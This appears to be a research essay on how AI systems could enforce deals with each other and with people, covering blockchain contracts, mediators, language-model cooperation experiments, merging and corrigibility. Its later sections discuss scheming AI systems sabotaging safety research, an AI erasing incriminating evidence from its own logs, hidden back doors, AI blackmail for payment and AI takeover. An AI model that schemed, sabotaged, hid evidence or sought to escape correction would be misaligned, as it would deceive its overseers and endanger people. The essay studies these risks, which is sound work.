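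Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, see blockchains as a useful test of commitment because programs on them already face determined opponents, with millions to billions of dollars at stake. In one of their examples, two drivers reach a junction and a mediator signals which of them should go fast, slow down or stop. Under one signal, a driver told to be cautious would gain 1 by going fast instead. A contract that destroyed more than that amount of the driver's money for disobeying would remove the temptation.

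The mediator may be corrupt. A driver in this example averages about 4.3 when the signals are random, but would get 7 every time if the mediator always sent the most favourable signal. The driver could therefore profit by bribing the mediator with anything less than about 2.7. Because the signals are supposed to be random, no single signal proves that anybody cheated.

On a blockchain, the computer that assembles the next block of transactions has a similar power, since it sees the transactions beforehand and decides their order. If A offers to buy a token for up to $105 and the price is $100, that computer can buy the token first and sell it to A for $105. Sun and colleagues also warn that an agent could flood the network so that other agents' commitments never arrive, or feed a contract false information, which the contract would then act on. In the coin swap, if an attack kept B from reaching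 the ledger until the deadline passed, A would end up with both sets of coins.

A contract may also depend on whether a party ran the AI model it promised to run. Cryptographic proofs can establish this, but in 2023 they slowed models the size of GPT-2 by a factor of 10 to 20. Most systems in use relied instead on monitoring and penalties, which fail when a party can gain more from a single violation than it would lose to the penalty. Sun and colleagues cite a $20 million loss from an attack that exploited such an imbalance. Two AI systems trading most of what they own would face the same problem on a much larger scale, because neither could put down a deposit worth more than what it could gain by cheating.

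### When the goods are power

The argument about the last message also applies to goods other than information. If A and B hand over factories one after another, one of them can still stop once it has everything it was promised. But A might be able to retake a factory, whereas it can't take back a file that B has copied. Whether that protects A depends on how much power it has left after its own transfers.

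Gradual release depends much more on the goods being information. If one party stops after sending most of a key, the other can work out the rest and complete the exchange alone. But a party that has received 90 of the 100 units of power it was promised can't compute the other 10. A gradual handover of power therefore has to rely on the prospect of future gains, or on a joint agent that sides with the party that was cheated.

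Cleve's bound still applies when two AI systems settle a deal over power by tossing a coin through messages alone, because the toss is still only an exchange of information, whatever it decides. But the unavoidable bias is probably a minor problem for most deals. With 1,000 rounds of the hidden-round protocol, a cheat would gain at most 0.05% of the difference between winning and losing, and adding more rounds would take few resources.

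Optimistic exchange is harder to apply to physical assets such as factories. The post office can open A's message without A's help, but a third party that had to deliver A's factory would need to control it already or be strong enough to seize it. The third party could stay idle while A and B kept to the deal, but they would still have to build it, check it and give it that power in advance.

Some of an AI system's power consists of information, such as the passwords and cryptographic keys that control its machines. A and B could exchange these by any of the methods above, but A would still know its old password after giving it to B. B gains exclusive control only when the machine stops accepting that password, so whoever can change which passwords the machine accepts becomes the third party that both sides have to trust.

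## What happens when language models are offered mediators and contracts?

Researchers have begun to give language models third parties that are simpler than a joint agent. Some, called mediators, take over a single move, and others only enforce a payment. The theory of mediators comes from the game theorists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz. Tennenholtz also named program equilibrium.

### How a mediator works

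*Mediators in position auctions* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) describes a mediator as a reliable entity that plays for the players who authorize it, in a way specified beforehand. It can't force anyone to use it, and a player who declines makes its own move.

In the prisoner's dilemma between A and B, suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Each player now has three options (A's payoff comes first):

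| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A delegates and B cooperates without delegating, the mediator defects for A because A is the only delegator. A gets 3, the same as if it had defected itself. If B defects, the mediator again defects for A, and A gets 1 either way. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. So delegating is never worse for A than defecting, and it is better when B also delegates. Delegating is also better than cooperating directly, whatever B does.

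Both players delegating is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is still one too, because a player who expects the other to defect gets 1 whether it delegates or defects. So delegating is safe even if the other player defects, but having a mediator doesn't guarantee that the players will cooperate.

With Dai's fallback clause, a transfer to a joint agent has much the same payoffs as using a mediator. But A and B have to build the joint agent, and in a merger they give it everything they own. A mediator usually exists already and takes over one move. Afterwards, both players still have their other assets and can decline to use it again.

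### Why a third player makes it harder

Early experiments used programs that learn by trial and error, not language models. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained two of these programs on a prisoner's dilemma, and the programs ended up cooperating less than 1% of the time. The researchers then added a mediator trained to maximise the total payoff of whichever programs delegated to it. The programs learned to delegate about 96% of the time, and the mediator learned to cooperate only when both delegated.

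With three players, the same kind of mediator gave them an incentive to exploit each other. Suppose each player has one unit, which it can keep or contribute to a common pot. The game doubles the pot and divides it equally among the players. If everyone contributes, each gets back 2 units, a gain of 1. If only two contribute, each of them gains 4/3 − 1 = 1/3, and the third gains 4/3 without contributing.

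A mediator that maximises its own clients' payoff will contribute for them whenever at least two players have delegated. The third player then does better by staying out, because it gains 4/3 instead of the 1 it would gain by joining. In equilibrium only two players delegate, and the total gain is 2 instead of the 3 possible if all three delegated. In training, the players' rewards settled at about 65% of the maximum, close to the two-thirds expected in equilibrium. With ten players, cooperation almost vanished and rewards were below 1% of the maximum.

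Ivanov and colleagues fixed this by also training the mediator to make joining at least as attractive as staying out. In the three-player game, the best such mediator contributes only 75% of the time when exactly two players delegate. The outsider then expects 0.75 × 4/3 = 1, so it gains nothing by refusing. The trained mediator contributed 77% of the time, close to the ideal, and rewards rose to 89% of the maximum with three players and 83% with ten.

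A mediator that contributed only if all three players delegated would also remove the temptation to stay out, because a player who did so would get nothing. But a single player that refused to delegate or malfunctioned would then end cooperation for everyone, whereas the 75% rule lets the other two keep cooperating at a lower rate.

Players can also break away as a group. Peleg and Procaccia (2020), in *Mediators and Truthful Voting*, give an example with five voters and four options, where the option with the most votes wins. Option *a* has two votes, and the other three voters rank it last but disagree about their first choice. If one voter breaks away alone, a mediator can make the other four vote for whatever that voter likes least. If the three who dislike *a* all switch to *b*, the two remaining voters can't outvote them, so no threat works. Monderer and Tennenholtz mostly studied equilibria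 that groups like this cannot profitably leave. When several AI systems negotiate, a deal that deters each one from leaving alone may still fail if some of them can make a side deal.

### Four mechanisms compared

Tewolde and colleagues compared mediators with contracts, repetition and reputation. They used six language models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. They prompted each model to maximise its own points.

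The models played four games. Two were the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used here, and a three-player version of the common pot, which multiplied contributions by 1.5. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the player who named the lower price receives that price plus $2, and the other receives it minus $2, so each has a reason to undercut the other until both name $2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to invest, and a partner decides whether to share the returns. If the investor invests and the partner shares, both get 10. If the partner keeps the returns, the partner gets 20 and the investor gets 0.

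The researchers then changed the games in four ways:

- With repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 80% after each round and could see the last three rounds.
- With reputation, players changed partners every round but could see a new partner's recent record. In one version they could also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- With mediation, players could delegate their move to a mediator whose whole plan they knew.
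- With contracts, players could agree on payments to each other that depended on what each did.

A contract can solve the prisoner's dilemma much as a forfeited bond does, except that a player who defects pays the other player. As with the bond, cooperating becomes the better move once the payment exceeds 1.

The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, and the players chose among the proposals by approval voting, in which each player can vote for as many proposals as it likes. A random draw broke ties. The vote let the players settle on one plan when they had proposed different ones, which the merge game gives them no way to do. The players then played the game, and could still refuse to delegate to the winning mediator or to accept the winning contract.

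Tewolde and colleagues tried every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. They put the payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates:

| | All six models equally common | After selection for high payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not measured |
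| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not measured |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Contracts and mediation did best, although the margins of error for mediation (0.08) and repetition (0.14) are too wide to be sure that mediation beat repetition.

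Tewolde and colleagues also proved that all of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among rational players, though the ones that depend on further rounds need those rounds to be likely enough. So the large differences in the table reflect how the models handled each mechanism. Everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism.

### Why reputation did so badly

The models cooperated fairly well in repeated games with a fixed partner, but cooperation fell by about half or more when partners changed every round. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet. In the common-pot game and the traveller's dilemma, most of the models free-rode or undercut in at least half of the first rounds, so there were many bad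 records from the start.

Models cooperated less when they could see the records of a partner's earlier partners. In theory, that information helps because it reveals whether a defection was a justified punishment. In further tests with the prisoner's dilemma, models under the reputation mechanism cooperated more when they saw fewer past rounds. They also cooperated more when another round was less likely, even though this should have reduced cooperation, since players who expect fewer rounds have less to lose by defecting. The standard theory of repeated games therefore doesn't explain how these models treated strangers.

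That matters for AI systems that would rely on direct cooperation, because reputation is useful mainly between parties that have not dealt with each other before. These models were weakest in that situation.

### What the models proposed

In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it a Nash equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games, where weaker models often proposed plans that failed. Contracts could be better still. In the common-pot game, 94% of them made cooperating at least as good as any alternative, whatever the others did. In the trust game, however, most models wrote a working contract only 50% to 67% of the time.

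The group didn't need every proposal to be good. In most settings, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time. Once a good contract was in force, the models easily identified cooperation as the right choice.

Delegating to a mediator caused more trouble, because GPT-4o and the Qwen model often failed to use one that would have benefited them. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best option but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Its average payoff under mediation was 0.24, while Claude and both Gemini versions got about 0.86.

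Contracts can also shift payoffs from one player to another, so an enforceable deal may still be uneven. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated without payments. Claude averaged 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes overly nice.

### Selection for high payoffs

The right-hand column of the table comes from a simulation in which users switch to the models that earn the most. All six models start out equally common. At each of 1,000 steps, models that earn more than average become more common and the others become rarer.

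Without a mechanism, selection removed the few models that still cooperated, so payoffs fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition, mediation or contracts, payoffs rose almost to the maximum. The models that declined under these mechanisms were mostly those that failed to delegate, wrote poor proposals or defected when cooperating would have earned them more. In one simulation of the common-pot game with contracts, the Qwen model earned the second-highest payoff at the start and the second-lowest at the end, because the models it had done well against disappeared.

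This is encouraging for deals between capable systems, because cooperation no longer depends on their being kind. But the simulation only changes how common the six models are, and doesn't include new models designed to exploit a particular mediator or contract. *AI Mediators* (2025) notes that an agent's success often depends on how its competitors are designed, and argues for mediating these design choices as well.

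### Contracts in code and contracts in words

In the games above, the software carried out every contract exactly, but real agreements can be incomplete or ambiguous. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) studied language models that negotiate the terms in conversation.

Two copies of the same model play on a four-by-four board of red and blue squares. Each needs to get from one corner to the opposite one, and gives up a chip of the matching colour for every square it enters. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue. A player scores 20 points plus 5 for each leftover chip if it reaches the opposite corner, and nothing otherwise.

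A player can promise to pay for its partner's move onto a square of the other colour, then later refuse. Breaking the promise saves a chip worth 5 points and can leave the partner stranded. Without a contract, the six models tested failed to keep an average of 32% of these promises. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models.

Before the game, the players could negotiate a contract about who would pay for which squares. In one version, a second language model acted as a judge and turned the agreement into a structured list, which both players had to accept. The game then transferred the chips automatically, much as the Airlock carries out permitted actions in proof-carrying contracts. In the other version, the conversation itself was the contract, and the judge reread it each turn to decide whether it covered the proposed move.

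On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 61% of the time without a contract and 79% with contracts enforced by code, but only 46% with contracts in natural language.

The judge doesn't seem to have caused this. Of the 1,155 moves it approved under natural-language contracts, only three were mistakes. The two kinds of contract also covered about the same number of squares, roughly 1.3 per player. Each player needed help with two, so the players had to fill the gap with further promises. They proposed an average of 3.0 of these per game under code contracts and accepted 1.4, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted under natural-language contracts.

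When a model declined a further trade, it cited the existing contract as its reason 94% of the time under natural-language contracts and 74% under code. The rate may be lower under code because a list of squares makes it easier to notice which ones are missing. Incomplete contracts did harm when the parties treated them as complete, and the same could happen with any third party that enforces only what its clients wrote down.

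Contracts also mattered less when players traded immediately, because the need for enforcement came mainly from the delay between a promise and its fulfilment. In a version of the game where players swapped chips on the spot, they achieved 93% of the maximum joint score on the same kind of board without a contract.

### When one side doesn't need the deal

On half of the 80 boards, only the red player could reach the goal alone. In these games, code contracts raised the blue player's average score by 68% and did not significantly change the red player's. Only 6% of these games left both players with a higher score than they could have earned alone, so a self-interested stronger party would often have had no reason to sign a contract.

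A third kind of contract let players share the points they earned for finishing, so the weaker side could offer points in exchange for help. In 10% of the unequal games, both sides then earned more than they could have alone, compared with none without a contract. But the terms were often lopsided, and in 39% of contracts only one player received anything from the other. When GPT-4.1 could see how dependent its partner was, the stronger side negotiated an average net gain of 12.9 points, compared with 5.1 when it couldn't.

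The problem of the last step arose on some boards. If both squares next to the goal were blue, the red player needed help at the very end, when the blue player might no longer need anything in return. Without a contract, the player who controlled the final squares broke its promise about 30% of the time. Contracts that shared the finishing points reduced this to 21%, since that player would lose its share if its partner didn't reach the goal.

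These results come from older or smaller models playing against copies of themselves, and for all but one model the researchers ran each combination of board and contract only once. The difference between code and natural language is large enough to take seriously, but stronger models might notice the missing squares.

### Mediators in a market

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) tested whether a mechanism still works when agents have to use it hundreds of times. They built a marketplace of 18 agents, all running the language model DeepSeek-V3. There were three goods, and each agent could produce only one of them. An agent lost 1 for each unit it produced and gained 3 for each unit it consumed of either of the other two goods. The agents therefore had to barter, but an agent that received an offer could take the goods and deliver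 nothing.

The market ran for 200 rounds. Ng and Shen added programs that always cheated: four after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight after round 150, by which time almost half of the traders were cheats. They compared eight sets of rules, measuring how much utility the average honest agent accumulated:

| What the agents had besides conversation | Utility per honest agent |
|---|---|
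| A mediator for individual trades | 1,556 |
| The ability to drop partners and seek new ones | 1,352 |
| An automatic regulator that fines and suspends | 1,288 |
| Nothing | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator, for a fee | 852 |
| The ability to pay to punish others | 685 |

The agents proposed designs for the mediator and voted on them at the start. Each design specified what would happen if both parties to a trade delegated to the mediator, and if only one did. The mediator could carry out the trade as offered, split the difference or cancel it. The agents then decided whether to use the mediator for each trade, and did so about 58% of the time.

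Mediation was the only arrangement under which honest agents gained more utility in each successive quarter of the run, even as the number of cheats grew. But conversation alone produced 78% as much utility as mediation. The agents remembered their partners' behaviour and met them repeatedly, so direct cooperation already produced much of the utility.

Contracts did best in the comparison by Tewolde and colleagues, but in the market they did worse than having no mechanism. Players in the comparison agreed on one contract and then made one decision, whereas agents in the market had to propose, review and sign a new contract for every trade. They completed 2,717 trades this way, compared with 8,330 under mediation. Of the 4,817 contracts they drafted, about 30% were rejected or expired, and agents breached 21% of those that reached the point of delivery. Mediation required one vote at the start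 and one simple choice per trade, and once both sides had delegated, neither could cheat. The effort each deal takes may matter as much as the strength of enforcement.

Ng and Shen then tried to break the mediated market using language models as the cheats. In the most effective attack, the cheats sent honest agents messages that mentioned real trades and added accusations nobody could check, such as that a regular partner was giving its best prices to someone else. They also flooded the market with tempting offers. Trades between honest agents fell by 28.5% in the first 50 rounds of the attack, and their utility over the whole run fell by 13.3%. The mediator could guarantee only trades that agents had already agreed to, so it couldn't make them willing to trade.

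The ranking is tentative because Ng and Shen ran each version only once. Their first attempt at an attack raised honest agents' utility by 14%, a change almost as large as mediation's 15% lead over the runner-up. They suggest those attackers accidentally helped by trading more, but chance may have contributed.

### Models that read each other's programs

Language models can also cooperate without a third party by writing programs that read one another. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understand such programs by showing them 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asking whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.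 Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

An accuracy of 88% could be enough for a one-time deal with the payoffs used here. Suppose A and B each cooperate only if they judge the other's program to be cooperative, and each judgment is independently correct with probability q. Then each averages

2q² + 3q(1 − q) + (1 − q)² = 1 + q.

A program that always defects gets 3 when the other side misjudges it and 1 otherwise, an average of 3 − 2q. Cooperation has the higher average if q is above 2/3. At q = 88%, cooperation averages 1.88 and defection 1.24. But nobody wrote those 239 strategies to fool a language model. A party that wanted to cheat would search for a program that the other side misreads, so accuracy against that party would probably be lower.

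In the second part of the study, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match lasted ten rounds. After a match, each side could study the other's code and write a new program, ten times in all. Some copies were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive copies tried to exploit their opponents more often but did not earn substantially more than them. The honest copies lost only a moderate amount to exploitation.

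The programs relied on reading their opponents' code mostly in the first match. Later programs tended to respond to their opponents' earlier moves, and in the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat. This makes the experiment a weak test of program equilibrium. Each match had ten rounds, so the programs could sustain cooperation through retaliation and had little need to read each other's code.

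When agents were selected for high payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated game, where two players collect coins on a grid and can profit at each other's expense, agents that pursued only their own payoff displaced both the honest and the deceptive agents.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, independently had language models rewrite programs in response to an opponent's code. They tested the method on coordination games and a cooperative foraging task. Success in these tasks shows that models can adapt to each other's code, but it provides little evidence about whether the method can hold a party to a deal it would rather break.

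### A third party that the researchers supplied

In these experiments, the researchers never asked the models to build a third party. The models wrote plans for mediators and terms for contracts, and the researchers' software carried them out. No player had to read the enforcer's code, find out which machine it ran on, or consider that a rival might have tampered with it. In the marketplace, the attackers could lie to the traders but could not attack the mediator.

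The mediator behaved exactly as described in the prompts, so trust in the third party was not at issue either. When GPT-4o failed to delegate, it misjudged its own interests, but an AI system offered a mediator by a rival could have good reason to refuse.

The third parties also held very little power, and only briefly. A mediator made one move or completed one trade, and a contract moved some chips or points. If the market's mediator had been unfair, the agents could have stopped using it the next round. A joint agent that already controls most of what its builders own would be harder to dismiss, so how agents behave with a few points at stake may be a poor guide to how they would behave with far more at stake.

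A closer test would give two models assets to pool and have them write the program that will control the pool. One model could have secret instructions to hide a back door in the program, which the other would have to find before handing over its assets. Researchers could then let the models transfer the assets all at once or in steps, and see whether the model that hid the back door waits to use it until the program holds enough to be worth stealing.

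## What would such deals between AI systems mean for people?

A deal that benefits two AI systems can harm everyone else. In the models so far, A and B care only about their own payoffs, so people's interests affect a deal only if A or B values people or needs something from them. People might be able to use the same methods to make their own deals with AI systems, or they might be left out of all the important deals.

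### From many agents to one

If AI systems kept merging until only one remained, as Dai suggested they might, people's interests would count only as much as the original systems had weighted them. Dai's doubt about whether the last two groups could merge applies only to minds that have to rewrite themselves. AI systems that can build a new machine together, with both watching, could keep merging until one remained.

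Dai also noticed that the argument assumes a mind maximises a fixed goal, a view he had criticised elsewhere. Some aims, such as answering philosophical questions, don't fit that view. He suggested that an AI system could satisfy those aims first and then maximise whatever remained. But a system that doesn't yet know what it values can't specify a joint agent's goals, and its rivals may act before it works out its values.

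In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai concluded that if AI systems can merge easily, sharing a legal system with them may not protect people, and AI systems that people can correct may be unable to merge with the rest.

### Would shared law protect people?

Dai's point about law was a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009) that people worry too much about what future robots will want. Someone forced to emigrate would look for a country with cheap goods, demand for their skills and protection from theft and violence, rather than choose one by how its citizens answer surveys about values. Hanson thinks people should judge robots the same way. While robots are about as capable as people, they make good trading partners as long as they obey the law. Once robots are far more capable, people will be more like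 retirees in a foreign country, who have little to sell but own property they can live on. People could live well if the robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with people.

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson adds that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace between people who look and act very differently, and that the parties only have to be similar enough to use these methods.

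Dai answers that merged AI systems don't need to keep the peace among themselves, so they have no use for law, let alone the same law that people use. Preserving today's legal institutions would then achieve nothing. The abstract of a 2024 University of Oxford lecture, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, also gives reason for doubt, arguing that people benefit from rules because they are forgetful, biased and bad at coordinating in large numbers, and that agents without those limits have less reason to value the rule of law.

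One commenter on Hanson's post asked why engineers who could make robots value obedience to the law wouldn't give them other good values too. Another thought that fair markets had only ever existed where something stopped the most powerful from cheating, so the law would have to prevent any single agent from taking control. That condition is hard to meet if the agents gain by merging.

Even AI systems that stay separate might leave people out. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) argue that two AI systems could respect each other's property but not that of people, who couldn't put up much of a fight. The AI systems might not see taking from people as theft, just as people don't consider a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his hens.

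Whether this comparison works depends on what the other AI system can see. Suppose A would gain 1 unit by taking everything people own, and its future dealings with B are worth 20. A does better to leave people alone if there is more than a 5% chance that B would stop dealing with it as a result. The threshold could be this low because people would own only a small part of a very rich world, which strengthens Hanson's argument. But if B can read A's program and see that A would rob only people, the chance that B would stop dealing with A is close to zero. If A and B have merged, A has no dealings with B to lose. So the better AI systems become at enforcing deals among themselves, the less protection people get from living under the same law as the AI systems.

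### AI systems that people can correct

Many safety researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can shut down or change both the systems and any successors they build. Dai thinks a corrigible system may be unable to merge with one that isn't.

Suppose people can correct AI system B but not system A, and the two consider building a joint agent. If B's owners can also correct the joint agent, they could wait until A has handed over everything and then delete A's goals from it, so A would refuse to build it. If nobody can correct the joint agent, B's owners lose control of everything B hands over, and a system that truly accepts correction would not arrange this without their knowledge.

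Being left out could put B at a serious disadvantage. Suppose A merges with a third system, and the merged agent grows by 25% a year because it uses fewer resources guarding against rivals, while B grows by 20%. If the two start out equal, the merged agent is more than twice B's size after 20 years. Dai concludes that any safety method meant to keep an AI system competitive also has to preserve its ability to coordinate with others.

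The difficulty seems smaller for deals short of a full merger. B's owners could let B place a fixed amount of computing time under a joint agent that neither side can alter alone, much as a company can put money in escrow without giving up control of itself. If both systems have owners, the systems could build an agent that accepts a correction only when both sets of owners approve it. But a system that has escaped its owners would have little reason to accept those terms.

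### Would AI systems coordinate so easily?

All this assumes that AI systems can build agents with the goals they choose. Leskelä and geohot doubted that opaque systems could understand each other well enough to cooperate. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems that may be working against their developers, raises a separate problem in *Making deals with early schemers* (2025). If a company has tried and failed to give an AI system the right goals, it isn't clear why that system would do any better with its own successor, especially if it had to work in secret and had fewer chances to test the result. The system also may not have had time to work out what its own goals are.

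Two such systems would struggle to build a joint agent that served them both, even if they trusted each other completely. This difficulty is a good reason to doubt that early systems will merge. It is less reassuring about later systems, which would be more capable and have a lot to gain from solving the problem.

### Could people take part?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect very capable AI systems to combine the two schemes. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, they describe two superintelligences that supervise the building of a third and hand it power a little at a time, until it can carry out their deal. They compare this to two rulers who seal an alliance by marrying and having a child, except that the AI systems would understand their "child" in detail.

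People probably couldn't take part in such deals. They aren't skilled enough to design a trustworthy mind, or to tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. An AI system could offer them tools for examining a design, but they couldn't tell whether the tools worked. An AI system able to build strong safeguards could also leave itself a way around them.

People can make some of the checks that any party to a joint agent has to make. They can confirm which program a machine is running, at least if they trust the chip, and they can make sure a bank or data centre takes instructions only from that machine. They can do both without understanding how a superintelligence thinks. Searching for hidden reserves is hard for everyone, and it would be especially hard for people facing an opponent that could plan further ahead.

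The remaining check, whether the program will do what the parties agreed, is harder for some programs than for others. People can read a short program that divides computing time. They can also use a proof checker to confirm a long proof that an AI system wrote, without trusting the system. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody knows of a theorem that can be proved about an AI system acting in an unpredictable world and would mean the system will be good for people. Their claim therefore seems right about a joint agent that takes over everything, but too sweeping about one with a small and precise job.

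People might ask one AI system to check another. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a fictional scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2026, the US government orders two AI systems to test each other. One is honest. The other has removed incriminating evidence from its own logs and points to whatever looks most suspicious in its opponent's. The human scientists find the results ambiguous. The scenario isn't evidence that this would happen, but a second AI's assessment is less useful to people who can't judge which of the two is right.

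Even a poor test might be enough to make an AI system keep its word, if the test is better than chance. Suppose an AI system offers people 10% of all future resources in return for its freedom. It gets 90% if it keeps the deal and everything if it cheats. People test it first, and never release a system that fails. If the test catches 20% of cheats and wrongly fails 5% of honest systems, planning to keep the deal is worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 and planning to cheat is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80. The system does better to keep the deal, even though the test misses most cheats. But if the test also fails 20% of honest systems, it is no better than chance. Planning to keep the deal is then worth only 0.8 × 90 = 72, so the system does better to cheat.

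Yudkowsky and Soares believe, in effect, that people have no test that does better than chance, because it would have to predict what a system will decide once it is far more intelligent. People would also have to keep refusing systems that fail the test. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a developer and its AI system both know that a reckless competitor is two months from building a superintelligence that would destroy them both. A developer in that position might release a system that had failed the test.

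### Deals in which the AI system goes first

The deal that Yudkowsky and Soares reject requires people to give up their power and then wait to be paid. Redwood Research proposes deals in which the AI does its part first and people pay it later. These deals are for early "schemers", AI systems that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to have much chance of taking over.

In Redwood's example, a system called CoCo-Q automates software engineering in March 2028 and quietly sabotages safety research. A more capable successor, deployed that December, later takes over. CoCo-Q can't count on the successor sharing its goals, so it might have preferred to help people stop the successor. It could have shown people how it deceives its developers, reported security flaws or stopped its sabotage.

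In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI system's interests. The system could spend part of the money once the developer had confirmed part of its work, as long as the spending did no harm. Most of the money would stay in escrow, perhaps for years, until better tools made it possible to tell from the system's records whether it had kept the deal. The foundation is useful because AI systems can't make legal contracts themselves, and because the system has to trust the trustees more than the developer.

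The terms depend heavily on that trust. Suppose an early schemer has a 1% chance of taking over and values resources in proportion to their amount. The chance that some AI system will take over is 30% without its help and 20% with it. People promise it 2.5% of future resources, which they can hand over only if they are still in control. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that they would then keep the promise, the offer is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 2.5% = 1%, the same as trying to take over. People's expected share rises from 70% to 0.8 × 97.5% = 78%, even if they keep the promise in full. But if the system thinks that chance is only 10%, it will want 12.5%. People's expected share is then 0.8 × 87.5% = 70%, so they gain nothing.

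Redwood therefore sees people's credibility as the main obstacle. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, suggests a way around AI systems' lack of legal rights. The company signs contracts with several people the AI system has named as trustworthy. Each person agrees to recommend publicly that AI systems work for the company, and the company agrees to pay them if the AI system turns out to have been safe and useful and would spend the money acceptably. Each person also promises the AI system to spend the money as it asks. Courts would enforce the contracts, but nothing would enforce the promises to the AI system.

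One commenter proposed to improve on this by having the company pay an escrow agent at the start. The trusted people would then only judge whether the system had earned the money, so they would not be tempted to keep it, but the company would have to lock up the money early. In the same discussion, Nardo had come to think that most of the credibility would come from particular people's habit of keeping promises, not from legal or cryptographic devices. If so, these deals depend on the kind of trust that a joint agent is supposed to replace.

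The AI system also has to believe that the offer is real. Its developer controls much of what it sees and could invent a contract to extract a confession. Nardo answers that faking the evidence gets harder as a system operates more freely in the world. An email from a trusted person is easier to forge than a video call. But a system with that much freedom is also harder to monitor. The article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, in the publication Transformer, describes a proposal for AI companies to mark genuine offers with a credible "honest" tag and to compensate systems they have deceived during tests.

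There is little evidence so far that payment works. Transformer reports an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tested whether a deal would stop the language model Claude 3 Opus from deceiving them. They offered it a chance to object to tasks it disliked, along with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude accepted the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers made the donation. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on the welfare of its models.

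What people ask for in a deal with an AI system matters as much as what they offer, because some things are harder to check than others. People can check a confession immediately if it comes with a working demonstration. Finding out whether the system did its best on a difficult research problem may take years. A promise not to seize power is worth very little if people can discover a breach only after the system has seized power.

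### Blackmail and other objections

Stephen Fowler, commenting on Nardo's proposal, feared that it would make blackmail by AI systems more credible. If a foundation can reliably pay an AI system for restraint, the system has a reason to threaten harm so that it will be paid not to cause it. Paying only for evidence and useful work would reduce this danger, but Redwood's list of what to ask for includes not trying to take over the company, which comes close to paying for restraint. Fowler also worried that individual researchers would start negotiating with dangerous systems on their own, and he suspected that no major government would accept the idea.

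Paying AI systems for confessions could also encourage the behaviour that people want to expose. Transformer gives the example of an offer of $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, which an AI system could read as an invitation to scheme and save the evidence. Redwood suggests paying only systems that were scheming and could help, but that would strengthen the incentive to scheme. The developer could instead pay any system that gives a true account of itself, including one with nothing to confess, holding the payment in escrow and taking it back if later tools showed that the system had lied. This would reward schemers for confessing without rewarding honest systems for starting to scheme. It works only if the AI system is patient enough to care about the escrowed payment and expects the later check to happen.

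An AI system may still lose more than it gains by confessing. The law professor Peter Salib, who favours giving AI systems contract rights, told Transformer that a system that reveals its bad intentions gives its developer a reason to modify it or withdraw it from use. The system would then lose whatever it might have earned by cooperating in the future. Redwood says the company should promise compensation for this loss too, but whether that works again depends on whether the system believes the promise.

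### The treaty agent in *AI 2027*

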